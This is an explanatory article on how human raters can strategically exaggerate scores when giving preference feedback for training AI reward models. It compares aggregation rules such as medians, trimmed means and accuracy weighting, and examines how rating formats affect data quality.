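The median also discourages exaggeration when all three scores differ. With scores of 3, 5 and 8, the median is 5. The rater who gave the 3 wants a lower result, but any score below 5 leaves the median unchanged, and any score above 5 raises it. Likewise, the rater who gave the 8 wants a higher result but can only leave the median unchanged or lower it. The third rater already has the result they want.

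The economist Hervé Moulin analysed such rules in 1980. The median is strategyproof if each rater has one ideal result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. It may not be if raters have other kinds of preferences. Suppose three people are setting how blunt a model should be, from 0 to 10. One of them wants a 2 but prefers a 9 to a 5, because they think a 5 combines the faults of the other two. If the others ask for 5 and 9, an honest 2 gives a median of 5, but a false 9 gives a median of 9, so this person gains by misreporting.

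LeGrand and Cytron state the guarantee for odd numbers of raters, because an even number leaves two middle scores. If the developer averages the middle two of 3, 4, 6 and 7, the result is 5, and the rater who wants a 4 can lower the result to 4.5 by reporting 0 instead. Always taking the lower of the two middle scores would remove this incentive.

The median protects the combined score better than the individual ones, because raters who can't move it may still exaggerate, as many did in the Cyprus and Karlsruhe experiments. If a developer trains a reward model on every individual score with squared error, the protection is lost, because squared error pulls the model's predictions toward the average score. The developer could instead compute the median score for each response and train on that. This requires several raters per response, so it won't work in the many projects where only one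 person judges each pair.

### Using medians to pick a winner

Moulin's condition describes a rater who wants a response's score to match their own opinion. A rater who cares instead about which response wins can gain by exaggerating, even when the median is used. Suppose two raters have scored responses A and B, and a third thinks A deserves a 7 and B a 6.

| | Scores for A | Scores for B | Highest median |
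|---|---|---|---|
| Third rater is honest | 4, 7, 9 | 6, 8, 8 | B, by 8 to 7 |
| Third rater gives A a 10 | 4, 9, 10 | 6, 8, 8 | A, by 9 to 8 |

The exaggeration pushes A's median further from the 7 this rater thinks it deserves, but A wins.

Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, defend a voting method in which voters grade each candidate in words, such as "excellent" or "passable", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, with further rules for ties. They report an analysis of a figure skating competition with nine judges. When the organisers added up points, every judge could have obtained exactly the order of finish they preferred by changing only their own scores, while medians left judges far fewer opportunities to manipulate the result.

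Balinski and Laraki also identify a case in which nobody gains by exaggerating. If voters who think better of one candidate always think worse of the other, the medians pick the same winner as a majority vote. They argue that this is also the case in which voters are most tempted to exaggerate. But real opinions fit this pattern only partly. In a 2012 French poll, 47% of voters gave the two main presidential candidates grades that fitted it.

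### Dropping the extreme scores

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Diving competitions with seven judges drop the two highest and two lowest scores, leaving three. Trimming seems to make exaggeration pointless, because an extreme score appears not to affect the result.

A rater can still move the mean by exaggerating when the developer drops the highest and lowest scores. Suppose five raters' honest scores for a response are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The developer drops the 2 and the 9, and the mean of the rest is 5.33. If the rater whose honest score is 3 reports a 0 instead, the developer drops the 0 and keeps the 2, so the mean falls to 5.

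*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the Cyprus study, showed that this problem is general and that people keep exaggerating unless the trimming is very severe. The most severe trimming leaves only the median score.

In *Consensus Seeking*, Franaszek and Lewandowski studied a version of the Borda count that ignores the juror whose scores are furthest from the average. They found that this rule motivates jurors to align with the average, and that it probably reduces manipulation when jurors already mostly agree about quality.

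The same pressure can make raters hide their opinions when they disagree. The HelpSteer developers averaged the three ratings closest to one another, on a scale from −3 (strongly preferring the first response) to 3 (strongly preferring the second). Suppose three raters give 1, 2 and 3, while a fourth strongly prefers the first response. If the fourth rater gives a −3, the developers drop it, and the average is 2. If that rater instead claims to prefer the second response and gives a 1, the closest three ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the average rounds to 1, which is closer to the rater's real opinion.

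### Exaggerating on everyone's behalf

LeGrand and Cytron proposed that raters report their honest scores and the developer use a program to calculate the equilibrium mean, which is the average that would result if everyone then exaggerated as effectively as they could. Raters can't gain by exaggerating beforehand, because the calculation already includes the exaggeration that would help them most.

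With five raters on a scale from 0 to 10, the developer can get the same result more simply by adding fixed scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the raters' five and taking the median of all nine. Moulin had shown that every strategyproof rule of this kind works by adding fixed scores and taking a median, provided it treats raters alike and can produce any result on the scale.

| Honest scores | Mean | Median | LeGrand and Cytron's rule |
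|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 8, 8, 8 | 4.8 | 8 | 6 |
| *Videodrome*, out of 100: 40, 70, 80, 80, 88 | 71.6 | 80 | 70 |

The second row shows the main advantage of LeGrand and Cytron's rule over the median. The two raters who gave a 10 have no effect on the median, but they influence the rule's result as much as they influence the mean.

The developer can also let the program exaggerate beyond the ends of the scale. The wider the range, the closer the result comes to the median. LeGrand and Cytron looked for the range that best reproduced the ordinary mean of critics' scores for 4,581 films. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best range ran from about −84 to 190, with a typical error of about 3.2 points. They assumed the critics had scored honestly and warn that other kinds of ratings may need a different range.

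These rules produce one number. LeGrand and Cytron cite a theorem by Lin Zhou showing that the guarantee doesn't extend to results with two or more dimensions if raters may have any single-peaked preferences. A developer could still take separate medians for accuracy and friendliness, as long as each rater's ideal score for one doesn't depend on the score for the other. A rater who wants a friendly tone only when the answer is accurate would violate that condition.

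### When a reward model combines the judgments

A reward model learns about many features of responses at once, so a developer who wants this protection has to apply the rule to the features. Kleine Buening and colleagues worked out when this is possible. In their model, labelers judge fixed pairs of responses, so a strategic labeler can misreport only by answering as if they weighted the features differently.

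An invented example shows how one labeler who overstates a preference for greetings can do the great damage described earlier. Suppose the training method estimates eleven labelers' weights, each at most 1, and picks the style of response with the highest total reward. Ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh cares only about slang, with a weight of 1. Style A has 9.9 units of accuracy. Style B has 0.1 units of slang and 10 units of greetings, which nobody cares about.

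| | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| The eleventh labeler claims to care only about greetings, with a weight of 1 | 9.9 | 10 |

B wins, although its true value to the whole group is only 0.1. The eleventh labeler can outweigh the other ten because their opinions are moderate and the false rating carries the full weight allowed.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that a strategyproof method with $k$ labelers can also do badly, producing a model worth only $1/k$ as much to the group as the best one. Their proof turns a training problem into an election in which each response is a candidate. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the matching voting rule. A theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, the counterpart of Gibbard's result on rules that use chance, shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences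 or always choose between the same two candidates.

Both kinds of rule can fail badly. Suppose a rule always picks the favorite response of the first of five labelers, who values A at 1 and B at just under 1. The other four value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The rule picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, even though B is worth about 5. A rule limited to two responses fails when neither is worth much to anyone.

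Choosing at random doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of the five labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all of them value the same second choice at 0.99. Picking a random labeler's favourite gives a total value of about 1, compared with 4.95 for the shared second choice. A rule that sometimes picked a labeler's second choice would do better here, but it would fail in the same way if each labeler had several favourites that no one else valued.

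### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid these worst cases by adding an assumption about what the model can do. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps.

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each labeler's choices, to estimate that labeler's weights and how uncertain they are.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
3. Because the weights are uncertain, find every set of medians that the data allow, and score each possible language model by the set that makes it look worst.
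4. Choose the language model with the best of these worst-case scores.

In the greeting example, ten labelers give greetings a weight of 0 and one gives them a weight of 1. The median is 0, so the lie has no effect.

The method assumes that the developer can increase or decrease each feature without affecting the others. The developer can then decide on each feature separately, based only on whether its median weight is positive or negative. A labeler who wants more jokes can't change a negative median by exaggerating how much they like jokes, because their weight is already positive. Real features are rarely this independent. For example, adding a greeting makes an answer longer, so a labeler who likes both greetings and brevity may have to give up some brevity to get a greeting. The method also assumes that the developer knows the relevant features in advance.

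Even under these assumptions, honesty is only approximately best, because the developer has to estimate the weights. A labeler who slightly likes greetings might seem to dislike them by chance, and exaggerating makes that mistake less likely. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss to the group} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

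Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of pairs each labeler judges, and $k$ is the number of labelers. The factors $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are larger when a labeler's pairs provide little information about the models the developer might choose. These factors depend on which pairs the developer shows, so labelers can't influence them.

Having each labeler judge more pairs lowers both limits, but adding labelers helps only if each one also judges many more pairs. Halving both parts of the group's loss would take four times as many labelers, each judging 64 times as many pairs. The five labelers hired by Whitfill and Slocum judged about 5,000 pairs each, so $n$ is high but $k$ is very small. Projects with thousands of occasional raters have a large $k$ but a small $n$.

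The part that shrinks with more labelers does so only if the median weight is also close to the average weight. This is a reasonable assumption when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so jokes would benefit the group as a whole, but the median is −0.1, so the method leaves them out. Hiring more labelers with the same mix of opinions would not change this.

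### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, took a different approach, in which raters earn or lose influence over time. In each round, raters report how likely response A is to be the preferred one. The developer averages the reports using each rater's current weight, trains the language model, and later learns which response was really preferred. It then updates each rater's weight:

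$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1 - \alpha \times \text{average of } (\hat p - y)^2\bigr)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the reported probability, $y$ is 1 if A was preferred and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ controls how fast weights change. Suppose a rater thinks A has a 70% chance of being preferred. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. A rater who exaggerates therefore loses more weight on average.

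Whether exaggeration helps a rater depends on the exact formula used to weight raters. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan's 2026 extension, gives an example of a plausible-looking formula that rewards it. Raters get a weight of 1 if their report was within 0.2 of the outcome (0 or 1), 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 60%, but 0.6 by reporting 80%. The extension also shows that raters are rewarded for joining the majority under a popular method that estimates their accuracy from their agreement with one another.

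Hao and Duan proved that, with honest raters, the average error approaches that of the best single rater as the number of rounds grows. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the upper bound on the remaining gap. In the extension's simulation with five raters, the most accurate rater had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the developer could ask only one rater per round, the best rater's chance of being asked rose to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. The papers give weekly rounds as an example, and at that rate 500 rounds would take almost ten years.

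The guarantee depends on Hao and Duan's assumption that raters want as much weight as possible over the whole process. An activist may care more about this month's model than about having weight later, and in the final round there is no later weight to lose. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast this assumption with their own, which is that labelers want to change the final model. Hao and Duan also argue, in their 2024 paper, that raters who want the system to pick their own report as the median will guess where the middle will be instead of stating their opinion.

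### Who decides what was accurate?

Hao and Duan first tested their method on summarising Reddit posts, but they generated both the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random. In the 2026 extension, the researchers used real data to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify radio channels as busy or idle. They trained it on reports from several sources that differed in accuracy, in 20 rounds of 20,000 examples. Their method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than any of the alternatives, including the median. But the reports came from radio measurements, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to changing weights.

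Whether a radio channel was busy can be checked later. The extension's other example is traffic, which California measures with nearly 40,000 sensors in its roads. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Mechanical Turk, have no such check. Small errors in the check do limited harm. For example, if it is wrong 10% of the time, a rater who thinks a channel is 70% likely to be busy does best to report 66%.

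No sensor can measure which of two answers about abortion is better. The 2024 paper suggests learning the preferred response from customers' experience. A rater would then gain weight by predicting what customers like. Someone who finds a joke cruel but expects 70% of customers to enjoy it should report 70%. The developer would get a good forecast of popularity but no record of the rater's objection. If one trusted person judged accuracy instead, that person's values would determine the result.

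When nobody knows the truth, peer prediction methods reward people based on how their answers relate to other people's. According to the 2026 extension, these methods mostly address one-off decisions, whereas developers collect feedback repeatedly.

### Charging groups that share a model

When the people giving preferences are also the customers, payments can discourage exaggeration even if there are no correct answers to check their ratings against. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals, that pay for one shared model. Each group reports how much it values different responses, and the provider trains the model to maximise the total reported value. Without further payments, a group can usually gain by understating the value of the response it likes least.

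One solution is to charge each group for the loss its report causes the others. Suppose one hospital values model X at $5, a second values model Y at $3, and a third values Y at $1. The provider chooses X, because $5 is more than the combined $4 for Y. If the second hospital claims Y is worth $10, the provider switches to Y. The first hospital then loses $5 and the third gains $1, so the second has to pay $4 for a model worth $3 to it.

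This could work for organisations with budgets and a clear stake in the model. It fits ordinary raters badly, because the developer pays them.

### Honest minorities and dishonest ones

Suppose three raters give a chatbot's answer about a medicine an 8, and two give it a 0 because they noticed the dose is dangerous. The median is 8. Suppose instead that the two low scores come from activists who dislike the drug's manufacturer. The five scores are the same, so a rule that uses only the scores must give the same result in both cases.

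The developer can choose how much power a minority has without rewarding exaggeration. LeGrand and Cytron show that the median's guarantee also holds for other fixed positions in the ordered list of scores, so a developer could always use the second-lowest of five. Any two raters could then give a dangerous answer a low final score, but two activists could do the same to a good answer. Nobody would gain by reporting a score lower than their opinion.

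When raters choose between responses, the median sometimes favours a minority's strong preference over a majority's mild one, which Balinski and Laraki consider an advantage. This also gives raters a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Suppose three raters mildly prefer A to B, scoring them 7 and 6, 6 and 5, and 5 and 4, while two others give A a 0 and B a 10. A would win a majority vote, but B has the higher median, by 6 to 5. The three raters can reverse this result by giving A a 10 and B a 0.

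A better rating form can collect information that rules for combining scores lack, such as the reason for a low score. If raters have to mark the sentence that gives a dangerous dose, a pharmacist can check it, and the developer can reject the answer whatever its median score. But if the developer averages the scores, an activist's 0 can still distort the result, even with a better form. Using the median can limit that effect even when nobody has time to check the rater's reason.

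Raters' reasons are harder to check on questions of value. Two raters who say that a joke insults their religion may be sincere. A reviewer can confirm what the joke says, but not how much their objection should count against the three people who laughed. The developer has to decide that openly, for example by setting how many objections are enough to exclude an answer.

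## What do these designs do to the quality of the data?

Most raters are probably honest most of the time, so a design meant to stop exaggeration also has to work well for them. A random vote or a limited budget might deter a few activists but make everyone else's answers vaguer. Researchers commonly judge preference data by the four measures below, and a poor dataset can score well on any one of them.

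| Measure | What it tests | How poor data can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether different raters give the same answer | The developer has removed the dissenters |
| Stability | Whether the same rater gives the same answer later | The rater gives everything the top score |
| Prediction | Whether the data predict judgments held back from training | The held-back judgments have the same bias |
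| Trained model | Whether a model trained on the data performs better | The test favours that kind of data |

### When the measures conflict

Suppose three raters score one explanation of the tides 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and each scores another explanation two points higher. If the form offered only thumbs up and thumbs down, all six answers would probably be thumbs up. The raters would then agree perfectly, but the developer couldn't tell that all three prefer the second explanation.

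Higher agreement can also come with a worse model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in all. About three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings 85% of the time.

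The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
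| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Training only on unanimous ratings guarantees perfect agreement, but it reduced toxicity least. This is probably partly because the rule discards about six in seven responses. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because averaging should leave only one label per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

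### Keeping or dropping the strength of a preference

Reducing graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" removes one way to exaggerate, but also loses information. In HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of losing that information by keeping the prompts, responses and starting language model the same and changing only how training used the labels. Compared with using only "chosen" and "rejected", multiplying the training loss by the strength of the preference raised accuracy on RewardBench by about one percentage point, whether or not the model had first been trained to predict helpfulness scores. Subtracting a margin based on that strength, as Meta did for Llama 2, added nothing without that earlier training and 0.3 points with it.

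The benefit therefore depended on the formula and varied by subject. Without the head start, multiplying the loss raised accuracy on the hardest chat questions from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered it on mathematics and coding from 97.9% to 96.0%.

Wang and colleagues also collected raters' written reasons, which might help a developer spot false ratings. The reasons didn't improve training. Models trained to write a comparison before choosing scored 88.1%, while similar models trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%.

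Ali and colleagues found a larger effect when they merged the points of their five-point toxicity scale. Training on all five points lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two. But the researchers also dropped neutral answers from the two-point version, so it had less data as well as less detail.

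Developers can also use preference strength to judge which labels to trust. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Strong preferences were more consistent than weak ones. A developer who keeps only strong preferences gets more stable data from honest raters, but also gives strategic raters a reason to call every preference strong.

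Kagrecha and colleagues tested whether finer scores help a developer learn about a population from a few raters. They asked 39 crowd workers from Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, to be answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used answers from up to 20 workers to predict how the answers of 19 others were distributed. One method counted how many people gave each answer and adjusted the result towards a typical distribution. The other was a small neural network that learned how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

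With answers reduced to two values, the network needed about 17 people to match a simple count of 18 people's answers. With five values it needed about 10, and with all eleven points it needed 54% fewer people than the count. Finer answers let the network learn, for example, that one rater is harsh. A 3 out of 10 from that rater may mean that others will like the response, while a 0 is a worse sign, but a thumbs-down would record both the same way.

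The network also needs training data, which reduces the saving. In the researchers' example, a developer who would otherwise collect 20 scores for each of 10,000 items would need about 20% fewer scores in total. The method might also learn to discount a rater who always exaggerates, but only if the people whose answers it is trained to predict are honest.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

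Some designs in earlier sections replace scores with choices between two responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time. A developer who switches formats to make ratings harder to exploit may therefore also change the opinions people express.

Bansal and colleagues had thirteen crowd workers score single responses from 1 to 7 and another thirteen compare pairs of the same responses, with ties allowed. They treated the higher-scored response as preferred and equal scores as a tie. They also had GPT-3.5 judge responses in both formats.

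| Result in the two formats | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement came from ties, and the two formats gave opposite preferences in only about one pair in seven. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between people, since different workers used each format. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others who had also compared pairs, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, is about 63%. The format may still matter, because the comparison between formats uses two groups of three, which should agree more often than one person and a group.

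In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, the same experts used both formats and agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them. To check whether this was only because the experts made so many comparisons, the researchers converted each expert's scores into choices on the same pairs of paintings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 29% when the choices came from their scores. The consensus was also more stable with comparisons. When the researchers split the experts into two groups, the groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with comparisons and 0.76 with scores. But the experts always scored the paintings first, so familiarity may have helped them with the comparisons.

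Scores and preferences match more closely when raters give both while looking at the same two responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the correlation between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90. Seeing two responses together may change how people score them. When Bansal and colleagues asked raters to score both responses side by side, the preferences implied by those scores differed from the preferences implied by scores given separately 58% of the time.

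The format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5's scores or comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. They measured how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the answers | Gain from training on scores | Gain from training on comparisons |
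|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Scoring each answer | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looked twice as good when people judged by comparing, but slightly worse when they judged by scoring. A developer who tests a new rating design in only one format could therefore misjudge it.

### Collecting both

A developer can also combine the two formats in one model. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary response of neutral quality. If $\theta_a$ is the quality of response $a$ and $\theta_0$ is the neutral level, the probabilities of a comparison $r$ between $b$ and $c$ and of a rating $t$ for $a$ are

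$$P(r) \propto f(r)\,e^{r(\theta_b - \theta_c)}, \qquad P(t) \propto g(t)\,e^{t(\theta_a - \theta_0)}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how often raters would give each answer if the two qualities were equal. With only two possible answers, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. The model learns the neutral level along with the qualities, so a thumbs-up and a comparison both provide evidence about the same numbers.

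In simulations with 100 items, mixing ratings and comparisons brought no benefit when both cost the same, pairs were chosen at random and every item mattered equally. Mixing helped when comparisons cost more, the best items mattered most, and the program used early ratings to choose which items to compare. In the most favourable case, a correlation with true quality that gave more weight to the best items rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. But that budget would have paid for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than a developer could normally afford.

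*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for choosing the best few items from a large pool. A program first asks evaluators mainly for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the good items, then gradually shifts to asking them to compare the contenders. At each step, it chooses the judgment that most reduces the expected loss from picking the wrong items, relative to the effort required. The method beat the existing alternatives in simulations.

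Both papers assume that raters' errors are random. Strategic raters could overrate a response early on to help it reach the comparisons, much as voters can exaggerate a candidate's score to help them reach the final in STAR voting. False answers can also affect other items. If raters have preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, a later rating of B changes the estimates for all four. Fageot and colleagues proved that changing one answer can move the fitted scores by only a limited amount, but a rater who gives many false answers can move them further.

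### How long should the scale be?

In the studies by Ali and Kagrecha, the researchers made the shorter scales by merging points of a longer scale after people had answered. The results therefore show what a developer loses by discarding detail, but not how people would answer on a shorter form.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, did collect separate ratings. Twelve graduate students and six AI models, including GPT-4o, scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six tests covering subjects such as toxic language, summaries and chatbot answers. The students used the scales in random order. The table shows agreement on a measure where 1 is perfect. The first two columns give estimates of how reliable each group's average score is, and the third shows how closely the two groups' averages agree.

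| Scale | Students | AI judges | Students and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The scale made little difference to agreement among people or among AI judges. Agreement between people and AI judges was highest on the 0–5 scale overall, but the best scale varied by task. For chatbot answers, it was 0.570 on the 0–10 scale and 0.517 on the 0–5 scale. Such differences may be due to chance, because there were only 25 items of each kind.

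All raters could give fractional ratings, such as 3.7 on the shortest scale, so the experiment tested the effect of changing the scale's endpoints, not the number of possible answers. In theory, a strategic rater in a large group uses only the endpoints, so extra points between them don't help. A developer can probably choose the number of points to suit honest raters. For them, five points seem to preserve useful detail that two would lose, but the evidence for going much beyond five is weaker.

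### Time, effort and what raters prefer

Each comparison can be quick, but comparisons can take a long time in total because there are so many possible pairs. The painting experts typically took 12 to 46 seconds to score a painting on all five aspects, and 21 to 28 seconds to compare two. But each expert had 50 paintings to score and 612 pairs to compare. Across all 15 experts, scoring took about 7 hours and comparing took 108.

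For the same money, hiring more people to score might therefore be better than hiring one person to compare. Rankings from three experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores, while a single expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts would need about 1.4 hours to score the paintings, while one would need 7.2 hours to make the comparisons. This is only a rough guide, since the two correlations are measured against different rankings and fewer comparisons might have been enough.

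In a small test with eight people, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing captions was slightly faster than scoring them (about 10 seconds per score), even though it required roughly twice as much reading. Participants described the comparisons as more natural and less ambiguous. In a similar test with paintings, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons made some raters agree more with the rest of the group and some agree less, although only two of the seven participants preferred direct ratings.

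Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, ran a much larger test. They asked 600 crowd workers to judge ten paintings with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by comparing every pair. Each worker then saw the three resulting rankings, without knowing which method produced each, and rated how well they reflected the worker's taste. Leaving out ties, 243 workers gave their highest rating to the ranking from comparisons, 107 to the one from stars and 98 to the one from numbers. The comparisons had an advantage because they required 45 answers from each worker, while the other methods required ten. The whole-number method took the most time per question, and many workers found it hard to keep their scale consistent.

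There is less evidence on how much effort designs that limit exaggeration require from raters. Labelers seemed to take only slightly longer when they also stated what the better response was worth than when they only chose it, and quadratic voting made more people drop out of a survey. Nobody seems to have measured how long raters need to understand a random final set or a second ballot, or whether they would like using either.

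### Testing the designs on raters with a stake

The raters in these studies mostly had no reason to exaggerate. Ali and colleagues did tell participants that their answers would help train future models, but had no comparison group that was told otherwise. The studies therefore show how well each format records honest opinions, and a different format might work better once some raters are strategic.

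Agreement and stability are also poor measures of data quality when raters are strategic, because a campaign whose members always give the lowest score would be perfect on both. An experiment would have to compare the formats when raters have a stake in the outcome and when they don't, and check the results against ratings from people who have nothing to gain.

Participants could work in groups of five and score four answers to each prompt. Some prompts would be about contested subjects such as abortion, and others about uncontested subjects such as the tides. The researchers would recruit equal numbers of participants from each side of the contested subjects. They would tell half the groups that a public chatbot will give the winning answers to its users, and tell the other half that their scores are only for research. Both statements would have to be true. Each group would use one of the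 rating designs, assigned at random.

| What raters fill in | How the winning answer is chosen |
|---|---|
| Plain scale from 0 to 10 | Highest mean |
| Same scale with descriptions and examples | Highest mean |
| Plain scale | Highest median |
| Plain scale | Majority vote on two answers drawn at random |
| Plain scale | Majority vote between the two answers with the highest totals |
| 100 credits, with a quadratic cost | Most votes |

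Four of the designs use the same form, so differences between them would come from the rule and from what raters believe about it. Everyone would get the same prompts, answers, pay and number of tasks. Groups would need to do several rounds and see the result after each, because people learn to exaggerate with practice.

The researchers would measure agreement within groups and ask participants to repeat some items a few days later. They would train the same kind of reward model on an equal number of labels from each condition, and promise participants that no product will use these models. A separate panel with the same mix of opinions but no stake in the outcome would judge new answers, to test how well the data and the reward models predict honest judgments. The panel should use both scores and comparisons, because the format of a test can favour one kind of training data. The researchers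 would record the time taken, dropouts and which design participants preferred.

Comparing groups with and without a stake would give an estimate of how much exaggeration each design allows. The prompts about the tides would help separate exaggeration from the effect of more careful reading. The most important question is whether a stake does less harm under one design than another. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two conditions takes about 350 people, but detecting a difference of that size between the effects of a stake in two designs takes about 1,400, and more if people in a group influence one another. It therefore makes sense to start with two or three designs.

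Suppose the reward models agreed with the panel this often (the figures are invented).

| Design | No stake | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scale, highest mean | 78% | 62% |
| Plain scale, vote on a random pair | 72% | 71% |

In a test with only honest raters, the mean would score six points higher than the random pair. If accuracy fell steadily as the share of raters with a stake grew, the random pair would do better once that share passed 40%. A developer that relies on paid contractors might then keep the mean, while one that invites the public to rate answers about abortion might choose the random pair.
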